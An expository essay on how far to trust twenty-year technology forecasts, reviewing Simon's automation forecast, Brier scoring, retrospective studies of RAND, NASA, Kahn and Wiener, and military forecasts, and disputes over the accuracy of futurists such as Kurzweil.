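# How far to trust twenty-year technology forecasts, and why rapid economic transitions are hard to predict

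## What a confident twenty-year forecast claims, and the argument against trusting it

Long-range technology forecasting means predicting, ten or more years ahead, what people will be able to build, how widely they will use it and what will change as a result. It became an organised activity in the 1950s and 1960s. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls those decades arguably the peak of futurism, when government money flowed to research institutes such as RAND, which devised a formal method for pooling expert opinion about the distant future. Many people distrust long-range forecasts, especially confident ones about a date some twenty years away. They have more reason for distrust if a rapid economic transition might happen in the meantime. Such a transition is a lasting jump in an economy's growth rate,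 or a lasting change in how it produces, that takes years rather than generations.

### Simon's forecast and the world of 1985

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), made one of the most quoted forecasts. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) gives the familiar date of 1965, but Muehlhauser, who checked the originals, dates the sentence to 1960. Simon wrote an essay that year on whether machines would manage the corporation, and the same subject makes up one of the three parts of his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, as *Expert systems and artificial intelligence in decision support systems* records. The twenty years therefore ended in either 1980 or 1985, the year the essay tried to describe.

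Simon based part of his case on programs that already worked. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture to two American naval colleges, Simon (1985) recalled a program that searched for proofs of theorems, computers that designed electric motors at Westinghouse by 1958, and a 1960 program that chose an investment portfolio much as a bank's investment officer would. The rest of his case was extrapolation, which Langlois (2002) quotes in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, an economist's rereading of the 1960 essay. Simon saw that programmers could already write complex information-processing programs and that engineers were quickly automating factory and clerical tasks. He concluded from these two trends that "much less than twenty-five years" would bring the technical means to replace people in every function of an organisation. He thought that matching the brain's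 problem-solving would probably take under a decade, and that matching eyes, hands and legs would take much longer.

By 1985 Simon was asking his naval audience why the field had only a few real-world applications, most of them recent. The strongest chess programs played at master level, but they examined a million or more branches before each move, while a human master examines about a hundred. Expert systems, programs that perform one narrow professional task, had begun to save money. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Robots lagged behind, and Simon told the officers that professors and naval planners were easier to automate than bulldozer drivers.

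Other researchers were nervous. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) discussed the risk of an "AI Winter", a collapse of funding after inflated hopes. One of the panel, Roger Schank, recalled assuring a colleague ten years earlier that he could do what he had promised in ten years, which he had not done. Meanwhile, people went on working. An American government table, *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 16 years and over*, shows 107 million people employed in 1985 and unemployment at 7.2%, a little lower than the year before. These figures test the forecast only loosely, because Simon had expected people to still have plenty to do.

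### Four claims in one forecast

Simon was plainly wrong about the date. RealClearHistory suggests that he may have been wrong only about the timing. A forecast like his can contain four claims, and this is a fair defence of one of them but not of another.

| Claim | Simon's version | What would settle it | How it stood in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible | Machines can do any human work | A working example; a missed date refutes nothing | Open |
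| It will exist by a date | Such machines will exist within twenty years | A test on that date | False |
| Many people will use it by a date | Firms will automate the tasks where machines have the greatest relative advantage | A count of users, against a threshold set in advance | Partly true: much automation, few AI applications |
| Society will change in a given way because of it | People will move toward maintenance, design and personal service | Evidence of the change, and evidence of its cause | Largely borne out, on Langlois's reading |

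Simon himself distinguished between some of these, writing that a forecast of what machines can do "says nothing of how we shall use them". Machines would "technologically" be able to do everything, but people would "economically" keep the work in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning the work at which machines beat them by the smallest margin. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms will then employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, although the computer is faster at both jobs. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) had similarly argued that as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between person and computer depends less on feasibility and more on economics.

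The outcome is a little strange. The capability forecast failed, yet Langlois finds that the essay's predictions about work hold up remarkably well. The comparative-advantage argument needed only a rough ranking of tasks, from those where machines help most to those where they help least, and it could survive a bad mistake about how good the machines would be in absolute terms. A forecaster can evidently miss the invention and still catch the social consequence. (A sceptic may reply that growth in service work was not a daring call in 1960, and the reply is reasonable. It is also hard to weigh without some standard of how difficult the forecast was.)

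More often the later claims depend on the earlier ones, and the probability that all of them are true falls with each added claim. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to a technology's being possible, 70% to its existing by 2046 if it is possible, 60% to its being widely used by then if it exists, and 50% to a particular social change if it is widely used. The probability that all four claims are true is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 20%, even though the forecaster gave each step at least 50%.

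### Accuracy, confidence and how to score them

Simon attached no probability to his forecast. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasting exercises he could score and found that few long-range forecasters give probabilities. Those who mention confidence tend to use words such as "likely", which people use for widely varying probabilities. Many forecasts are also too vague to score. To check a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a scorer would have to decide what a high-IQ machine is. A 1972 forecast was specific enough to check against measurements, since it put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000.

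Accuracy is how often a person's forecasts come true, and confidence is the probability the person gave them. A forecaster is well calibrated when the two match, so that about 70% of the things they consider 70% likely happen. One miss therefore proves little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong about one time in ten when they give a probability of 90%. Simon's forecast, taken alone, could have been one of those misses.

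The standard way to combine accuracy and confidence in one number comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score, in its common form, is

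B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of 100 forecasts a 90% chance and 36 come true. Each hit adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each miss adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (36 × 0.01 + 64 × 0.81) / 100, or about 0.52. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25, and someone who said 36% every time would do slightly better, at 0.23. The gap between 0.52 and 0.23 is 0.29, the square of the difference between the stated 90% and the actual 36%. All of it comes from overconfidence, because the forecaster could have avoided it by saying 36% each time, even with the same 36 forecasts coming true.

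To show skill, a forecaster must beat a baseline, a simple rule such as always saying 50%. Calibration without a baseline can mislead, because anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50% to heads on a fair coin. Accuracy can also mislead when the forecast is easy, as in Muehlhauser's example that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. For technology, the natural baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". Past long-range forecasts can seldom be compared with either, so even a good hit rate may show only that the questions were easy.

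### From yearly chances to twenty-year chances

A forecast about what will happen by 2046 covers many years in which the event could come. The hazard rate, h, is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of passing one year without it is 1 − h, and the chance of passing T years without it is (1 − h)^T. The chance that it arrives at some point within T years is therefore

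1 − (1 − h)^T

At 5% a year, this comes to about 40% over ten years and 64% over twenty. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues do the same calculation for nuclear war, assuming a 1% chance each year, and get 63.4% over a century. They also describe how people get this wrong by adding the yearly chances, which gives 100%, or averaging them, which gives 1%.

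The formula assumes the hazard is the same every year. If it changes, the forecaster multiplies together each year's chance that the event does not happen and subtracts the product from 1.

Even a high total probability gives very little information about the date. If an event that hasn't yet happened has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, it is more likely than not to happen within fourteen years. But at the start, no single year has more than a 5% chance of being the year it happens, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from the third year to the forty-fifth. Someone could be right to expect a rapid economic transition and still be able to say almost nothing useful about its onset, the year in which it begins.

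### The argument for distrust

The case against confident twenty-year forecasts has four premises.

1. Long-range forecasts that somebody later checked have failed more often than their confident language implied.
2. The causes of those failures still operate.
3. Rapid economic transitions are among the hardest things to date.
4. AI might cause one within twenty years.

So confident forecasts for the 2040s deserve little trust.

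The first two premises alone would justify trusting forecasts less in general. The other two extend that caution to forecasts that never mention AI. A projection of energy demand or car ownership in 2045 usually assumes that the economy will work roughly as it does now, so any doubt about that assumption applies to the projection too.

The conclusion also applies to people who expect nothing much to happen. A forecaster who is 90% confident that twenty years will pass without a rapid transition has to believe that the annual chance of one is about half a percent or less, while 90% confidence in a transition requires an annual chance of about 11% or more. These thresholds assume that the chance is the same every year, but the range between them is wide, and anyone whose estimate falls inside it should not be that confident in either direction. Premise 4 can therefore support the conclusion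 even if an AI-driven transition is fairly unlikely.

All four premises are compatible with the view that some of the distant future can be predicted. Tetlock and colleagues call people who expect such pockets of predictability in long-range political forecasting Moderate Meliorists, and contrast them with Radical Skeptics, who expect it to turn quixotic quickly. In the study's analogy, structural engineers cannot give the day on which a house will slide down a hill, but they can estimate how fast the risk rises with the slope, the soil and the storms. A well-founded estimate of 40% is a kind of knowledge, even though it leaves the outcome uncertain. Some writers hold a much stronger view than the argument requires, that nothing can be known about the distant future. That view is hard to reconcile with the argument, because premise 2 supports the conclusion only if the causes of past failures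 will persist, which is itself a claim about the future.

A large set of precise, dated forecasts, collected without regard to how they turned out, would count against premise 1 if their stated probabilities matched how often the events happened. Muehlhauser searched for a sound study of long-range accuracy and found none free of serious flaws. This weakens the case on both sides, because believers in long-range forecasting cite selected successes and disbelievers cite selected failures. When a forecaster gave no probability, a scorer also has to guess how much confidence "will" expressed.

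Premise 2 would be weaker if forecasters had fixed the causes of past errors. Weak incentives may be one such cause. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies went back to check them. Forecasting tournaments and calibration training might help, but direct evidence would be good scores on twenty-year forecasts made under the new conditions, which would take twenty years to collect. Premise 3 would be weaker if forecasters had named a narrow range of onset years beforehand and beaten a constant-hazard baseline for several past transitions, since a single success could be luck.

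Premise 4 would fail if some bottleneck kept the hazard close to zero however capable the machines became. Simon described a possible bottleneck in 1985, when he expected applications to spread gradually because they would need enormous investment in hardware and especially software. Evidence of a hazard well above 11% a year would justify confidence that a transition is coming before 2046, but would leave open what the economy would look like afterwards.

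## How often long-range forecasts have come true

The first premise is about the past, so researchers can test it by collecting old forecasts and checking what happened. The largest collection of exclusively long-range forecasts comes from Bryce, a consultancy that Open Philanthropy hired to check at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes the method and results.

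Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents that it considered rigorous. One only cited other people's forecasts, which left 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. These include RAND's 1964 survey of experts, two NASA studies of space technology, several United Nations projections and *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 book on population and resources. Bryce's analysts extracted 769 forecasts and discarded eight as too vague. They managed to verify 435 of the remaining 761, usually from two or more independent sources. They left the rest unscored because they ran out of time or could not establish what had happened.

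### What happened to 435 forecasts

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside it. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%.

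| Grouped by | Group | Forecasts checked | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 10 years | 47 | 16 (34%) |
| | 11–20 years | 128 | 42 (33%) |
| | More than 20 years | 260 | 94 (36%) |
| Subject | Demographics | 135 | 56 (41%) |
| | Natural resources | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| | Technology | 128 | 47 (37%) |
| | Energy | 32 | 10 (31%) |
| | Environment | 24 | 7 (29%) |
| | Economy | 91 | 17 (19%) |
| Method | Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 38 (48%) |
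| | Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 15 (41%) |
| | Models | 109 | 41 (38%) |
| | Games and scenarios | 133 | 40 (30%) |
| | Expert opinion | 61 | 10 (16%) |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

Mullins's counts imply that in about 187 of the 283 failures, the predicted event had still not happened when the analysts checked, around 2017. Some were inventions that never arrived, and others were quantities that never reached the predicted level. For instance, the OECD's forecasters expected Japan to have 133 million people in 2000, but its population peaked at about 128 million. In the other 96 or so failures, the event happened, but outside the allowed years.

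Mullins also reports that forecasters were as likely to put an event too early as too late, but this counts only events that happened. If the predicted date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, the forecast was too early by an unknown number of years, so it is left out of the calculation. With those cases included, forecasts would be too early more often than too late.

Hardly any of these forecasters gave probabilities, so the analysts used a dictionary to infer them from the wording. They treated "will", "should" and "likely" as meaning a chance above 60%, and they excluded forecasts that used "may" or "could". Well-calibrated forecasters would therefore have been right more than 60% of the time, but these were right 35% of the time. A forecaster could fairly object to the timing rule, since "by 1984" does not rule out 1975. If everything that had happened by the time of the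 check counts as a success, regardless of timing, the figure rises to only about 57%. This is decent support for the first premise, although it depends on a dictionary that the forecasters never agreed to.

Forecasting method may explain only part of the gap in success rates, because the table in effect compares a few documents on different subjects. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from the RAND survey. Most of the quantitative trend forecasts come from three documents, whose success rates were 68% (a NASA study), 43% (a UN study of urban and rural population) and 20% (a UN study of agriculture). The poor result for economic forecasts may also partly reflect method, since just over half of them came from scenario exercises, which did badly in general. However, that result draws on eight documents and is the most directly relevant to rapid economic transitions.

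Some of the successful forecasts were also easy to get right. *Agriculture 2000*, a 1983 study by the research institute Battelle, was the only document with a perfect score, seven out of seven. Its forecasts covered the whole period from 1983 to 2000, so an event counted if it happened at any time in those 17 years. One forecast was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a significant share of American farms. NASA's forecasters got credit for predicting that the space programme would collect more data between 1975 and 2000 than it had in 1974.

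### A window that widens with distance

The success rates for the three horizons are nearly identical, and Mullins concludes that no time frame was more accurate than another. These rates do not show that a thirty-year forecast is as good as a ten-year one, because the scoring rule allows an error of 30% of the horizon. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still succeed, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine.

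Counting the predicted year itself, the number of years that count as a success is

W = 1 + 2 × 0.3 × T

where T is the horizon in years. Mullins used this to work out how often an uninformed guess would succeed. The calculation assumes that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest horizon in the sample (36 years) and the largest error in the trimmed data (23 years). The chance that a guess succeeds is then W/59.

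| Horizon | Years that count as a success | Chance that a guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | 7% |
| 10 years | 7 | 12% |
| 20 years | 13 | 22% |
| 30 years | 19 | 32% |

At ten years, forecasters succeeded 34% of the time, nearly three times as often as a guesser would. Beyond twenty years they succeeded 36% of the time, but a guesser's success rate would rise from 23% at 21 years to 38% at 36 years. Forecasters' lead over guessing was therefore about 22 percentage points at ten years, and it had shrunk a great deal or disappeared at the longest horizons. This calculation overstates the guesser's success at every horizon because it assumes that every event happens within 59 years, and many may never happen. Unless long-range events are much less likely to happen at all, correcting for this would not change the pattern, and the similar success rates under this rule would still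 indicate that accuracy falls with distance.

Two entries in Mullins's database show how strange the results can be. RAND's experts expected scientists to create primitive artificial life in the laboratory by 2000. The analysts dated the event to 2010, when the J. Craig Venter Institute made a self-replicating synthetic cell. The forecast counts as a success because its 36-year horizon allows an error of almost eleven years. The same experts expected a universal satellite relay system to improve worldwide communication in 1984. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, achieved global coverage in 1969. Although the system was in use by 1984, this forecast counts as a failure because it was off by fifteen years and its twenty-year horizon allows an error of only six.

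The comparison with guessing also weakens one of Mullins's main findings, that every method beats an uninformed guess. Averaged over all horizons, guessing succeeds 21% of the time. Trend analysis, models and scenarios clearly did better, but expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time once the analysts had removed outliers. The statistical test could show only whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and Mullins counted any method that wasn't significantly worse as better.

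### Earlier studies of technology alone

Bryce's analysts had done similar work before, when the firm was called the Tauri Group and its client was the US Defense Department. Those studies covered only technology and included short forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, its method and how far ahead it looked, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Shorter forecasts were more accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates, which were 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for forecasts of eleven years or more.

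The scoring rule was the same ±30%, so the fall is worse than it looks. Long forecasts had more years in which to succeed and still did much worse. On the scale in the table above, a guesser would get about 17% at fifteen years. (That scale belongs to a different set of forecasts, so this is only a rough comparison.)

A larger follow-up in 2012 again found that short-term forecasts were more accurate than medium- and long-term ones. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a random guess.

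The 2018 study found no such decline, partly because it contained no forecasts shorter than ten years and so could not have detected a drop between, say, five years and fifteen. It also included slow-moving subjects such as population, but that can't be the whole explanation, because its technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, far above 14%. The two NASA studies seem to account for much of the difference. Together they supplied 65 forecasts, of which 34 succeeded. If Mullins classed all of those as technology, which seems likely, the other technology forecasts succeeded 13 times out of 63, or 21%, which is the same as the guesser's average.

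Fye and colleagues also found that expert methods produced the highest share of forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods predicted the dates most accurately. In the 2018 data, however, about a third of the expert forecasts had come true by the time of the check, whether or not on the predicted date, compared with about two thirds of those from quantitative trends. Almost all the expert forecasts came from RAND in 1964, so the result may reflect that one panel rather than experts in general.

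### RAND's experts and *The Year 2000*

The panel deserves a closer look, because its survey was a serious attempt to do the job well. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked 82 people, about half of them from outside RAND, what the world would be like in 1984 and 2000. They used the Delphi method, RAND's procedure for pooling expert opinion, in which participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Mullins credits the document with 11 successes out of 61, or 18%. (The printed percentage is 16.4%, which is what ten successes would give.)

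One success was the forecast that the world's population would reach 4.3 billion in 1984. It passed that level in 1979, within the allowed six years, and was close to 5 billion by 1984. The panel also correctly forecast that birth rates would keep falling. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5.1 in 1964 to 3.6 in 1984. The failures include forecasts of a permanent base on the Moon and a crewed flight past Mars, both by 1984. The panel also expected that by 2000 people would have landed on Mars and would be mining the Moon for rocket propellant. In 1964 the experts understandably expected rapid progress in space travel to continue, but it soon stopped.

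In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the founding texts of professional futurism. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely.

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight experts from industry and universities independently graded each forecast on a five-point scale. The grades ranged from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second-best. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of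 computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation lasting months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining.

Accuracy varied widely by subject. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, and about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct. In every other field, including defence, materials and transport, the panel judged less than about half to be correct. Albright, quoted by Kott and Perconti, suggests this is because computers and communication equipment were already becoming steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and forecasters could see the trend. The result counts against blanket scepticism, because someone who trusted only the computing forecasts would mostly have been right over 33 years. But a reader in 1967 would have needed to know in advance which trends would last.

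Kahn and Wiener were also unusually open about their confidence, but their wording was ambiguous. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation had a "great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser considers two readings. If they expected 90–95% of the list to come true, they were hugely overconfident. If they meant only that most items had a "great likelihood", which might be anything from 65% to 90%, they were less overconfident. He prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That corresponds to probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so the items on the first list should have been above 83%.

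Forty-five of the hundred forecasts came true. The forecasters' Brier score would therefore be 0.45 if they gave each forecast a 90% chance, and about 0.29 if they gave each 65%. Either score is worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%.

In the same book, the forecasters warned that uncertainties are usually very great in any study that looks more than five or ten years ahead. They presented their main scenarios as aids to thinking that might well be improbable, but they did not apply the same caution to the list. Mullins separately checked 32 forecasts from the book, many of them figures for population and output, and found that 12 (38%) had succeeded.

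Both results also hold for earlier forecasts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists predicted their own subjects no better than other people. Forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself, so Simon, who did better on work than on machines, looks like an exception. Wise also found that predictions of a continuing status quo were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a sceptic would not have done much better by always predicting that things would stay the same.

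### Military technology in 2020

The best evidence against the first premise comes from Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, then chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory. They looked for works published between 1990 and 2000 that forecast military technology for 2020, and kept five that had enough technical detail: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army project on future warfare, and a thriller by Ralph Peters, then an Army intelligence officer. A few of the Army project's forecasts were for 2025.

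They extracted 81 statements from these sources, such as "A robotic (unmanned?) ground vehicle will be used as a scout". They left out anything too vague to assess, specific to naval or air operations, or about nuclear, chemical or biological warfare. They merged similar statements from different sources and removed qualifications, so a forecast that something might be possible by 2020 if research went well became a forecast that it would be available.

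Ten senior civilian Army scientists then graded the statements, using public information. At least four of them graded each statement independently. A statement counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the developed world, the technology was on sale, was in use even experimentally, or had reached level 8 on the Defense Department's nine-level technology readiness scale, which means engineers have built the actual system and shown in tests that it works. Graders could give partial credit. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the graders who knew the subject best.

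The average score was 0.76, and 81% of the statements were at least half true. For 89%, researchers had made significant advances and were still investing in the technology, but this measure is very generous because it gives credit for things that do not exist yet. Kott and Perconti repeated their conclusion after the target year had passed. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition.

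As in *The Year 2000*, information technology was easier to forecast. Statements about sensors, cyber warfare, and command and control averaged 0.87 over 38 statements, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65 over 43. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lowest figure, 0.50 for weapons that need a direct view of the target, is partly an artifact. Four of the nine statements in that category form two pairs that nearly contradict each other, so about half of those four would be right whatever happened. For example, Peters expected an aircraft with an electromagnetic gun, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on air or ground platforms.

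Easier grading certainly explains some of the gap between 76% and the much lower figures elsewhere. Kott and Perconti counted a technology that arrived at any time up to 2020, whereas Mullins's analysts would have failed one that arrived too early. RAND's forecast of a satellite system would have passed under Kott and Perconti's rule, as would its forecast of automated libraries, which Mullins's analysts failed for arriving thirteen years early. But easier timing would not have brought the RAND panel up to 76%, since only about 36% of its forecasts had come true at any date by around 2017, so the military forecasters were either better or had an easier task.

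These forecasts may have been easier to get right than other long-range technology forecasts. A major American weapons programme takes around two decades to go from concept to first operational use, as Kott and Perconti note, and the underlying science often takes ten more years. Someone writing in 1996 about the equipment of 2020 could therefore look at what laboratories and contractors had already begun. Military planners can also help make their own forecasts true by funding what they expect. Some of the forecasts were easy to meet, such as the one that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Nobody has compared the 81 forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that every system under development in 1996 would work by 2020.

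Slow procurement doesn't fully explain the result, because it affects tanks and guns at least as much as sensors and networks, yet the forecasts about weapons and vehicles did worse. The average score of 0.76 is also more impressive than it first seems, because forecasters who had written "possible, if" were graded as though they had written "will". These forecasters were hardly overconfident, so the first premise seems to be false for this group.

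Two smaller results support this. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters sorted 18 possible developments into nine that would happen and nine that would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 judgements (72%) had proved right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Kott and Perconti also cite TechCast, a long-running project whose experts predict when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries. Its ten-year forecasts were typically off by one to three years, although the people judging when a technology had reached 30% also seem to have relied on expert opinion.

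The premise therefore holds for the broad collections and for both famous exercises of the 1960s, but fails for at least one specialised field that plans decades ahead. None of these success rates measures what forecasters left out. The graders checked only predictions that had been made, so a forecaster lost no points for missing the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, and it applies equally to a list of innovations for the year 2000.

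## Why scorers disagree about the futurists' record

The forecasts in those collections came mostly from institutions and expert panels, but people who distrust futurism more often have individual writers in mind. Two assessments of such writers, published within three months of each other, reached opposite verdicts. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judged predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, which the research firm Arb had collected and scored. Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, graded well-known futurists and found that the best of those he could score was right 10% of the time.

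### Two samples and two grading rules

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted people who had thought about technology but had not become famous for being right. He half-remembered that science fiction has a "Big Three", searched for the phrase and took the names that came up. Arb's researchers gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and pulled out every prediction about technology they could find. They and their contractors scored each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

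The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The percentages exclude ambiguous cases and near misses. "Difficult" means a score of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, where 1 means something already generally known.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | Share right, difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
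| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad. He admits he had no numerical benchmark for "fine" and judged by how hard the predictions looked. He also chose not to ask Arb how confident the writers had been, because he cared more about whether they could make non-obvious predictions that sometimes came true.

Luu, a programmer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. If a prediction joined two things with "and", both had to happen. He left out predictions that something "may" happen. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who argues that technological progress accelerates, got 4 out of 59 (7%). Patrick Dixon, a business futurist, got 8 out of 79 (10%) for the opening of a 1998 book, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for the part of a 1997 book that Luu read. Luu considered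 Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt too vague to score. Three others had made few predictions or had written mostly about dates still to come, and he found none correct among the predictions he could check.

Luu thinks Karnofsky overstated the novelists' accuracy by dropping near misses, which Luu counts as misses. But even if all 69 near misses count as wrong, the three novelists together were right 37% of the time. Luu also disputes some of the hits. One passage that Arb scored as unambiguously right consists of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sports, and it is hard to see what could have made it wrong. Still, Luu accepts that the novelists would score well above the futurists he assessed if near misses were counted as wrong. The two assessments conflict less than their headlines do, because they mostly cover different people.

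### One sentence, two verdicts

In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this prediction wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years later, and one of Arb's researchers replied that the passage was about mass travel, since it describes a frail aunt who lives on the Moon and wants visitors. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the prediction came true only under the reader's.

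The same reader disputed a prediction that Arb had scored as a success. Heinlein had predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb had counted autopilots and an airborne command post as close enough. Arb's researcher agreed to change the verdict to ambiguous and offered the reader a $10 reward, but the reader still thought the prediction was simply wrong.

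Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use a telephone screen to see their callers, study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky says this prediction would have impressed him even in 2004. It was right as a claim about what a phone can do, but much weaker if it means that people would normally see whoever they were calling, because most calls in 2014 still had no picture.

Luu chose the more demanding reading of a similar sentence by Kaku, which says that we will speak to our appliances and they will speak back. He marked it wrong because he thought it implied that talking appliances would be everywhere, although the sentence doesn't say how common they would be. Grading predictions "as written" evidently still takes interpretation. Luu also graded two of Dixon's underestimates differently. Dixon expected thousands of amateurs to broadcast over the internet from garages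 and bedrooms, and Luu marked this wrong because far more people did so. Dixon also expected digital cameras to replace 35mm film for consumers by 2010, and Luu marked this right, although the change happened faster than Dixon expected.

The disagreement remains when a language model does the scoring. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 model one of Asimov's newspaper articles. It found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave 7 of them the same score. Its scores were generally harsher. The number of predictions it extracted varied from 12 to 17 between runs, and an earlier model's had varied from 6 to 17, so the denominator of the success rate changed too. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is weak evidence that Arb was right. Once someone has chosen a scoring rule, a model could be useful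 for applying it to many authors.

### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

The widest disagreement is about Kurzweil, partly because he graded himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups give the 86% accuracy rate that his admirers quote.

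He read some of his predictions very generously. He counted things as "essentially correct" if he thought they were only a few years away, because the book gave decades rather than years. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing, and he counted devices carried in shirt pockets as meeting that description. He also counted his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye as a success because some existed, including military ones.

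Luu calculated his 7% from a Wikipedia list, not from those 147 predictions. One of Kurzweil's business partners had cited the list in support of the 86%, and its dates run from 1985 to 2019. The two figures therefore differ because Luu scored different predictions, some of them for twenty years ahead, and graded more strictly.

Outside graders' scores for the 2009 predictions fall in between. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. In one group, 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", compared with 30% in a second group recruited through a volunteering site. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, only 24% of those ratings were "true"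 or "weakly true", and 52% were "false".

Luu objects to adding up ratings this way because volunteers could skip predictions. He instead averaged the ratings for each 2019 prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". But averaging pushes a prediction's score towards the middle whenever volunteers disagree, so this doesn't mean that Kurzweil's accuracy was 3%. Only 32 of the averages (30%) rounded to "false". Skipping can't have mattered much for the 2019 predictions, since 24 of the 34 volunteers rated all of them.

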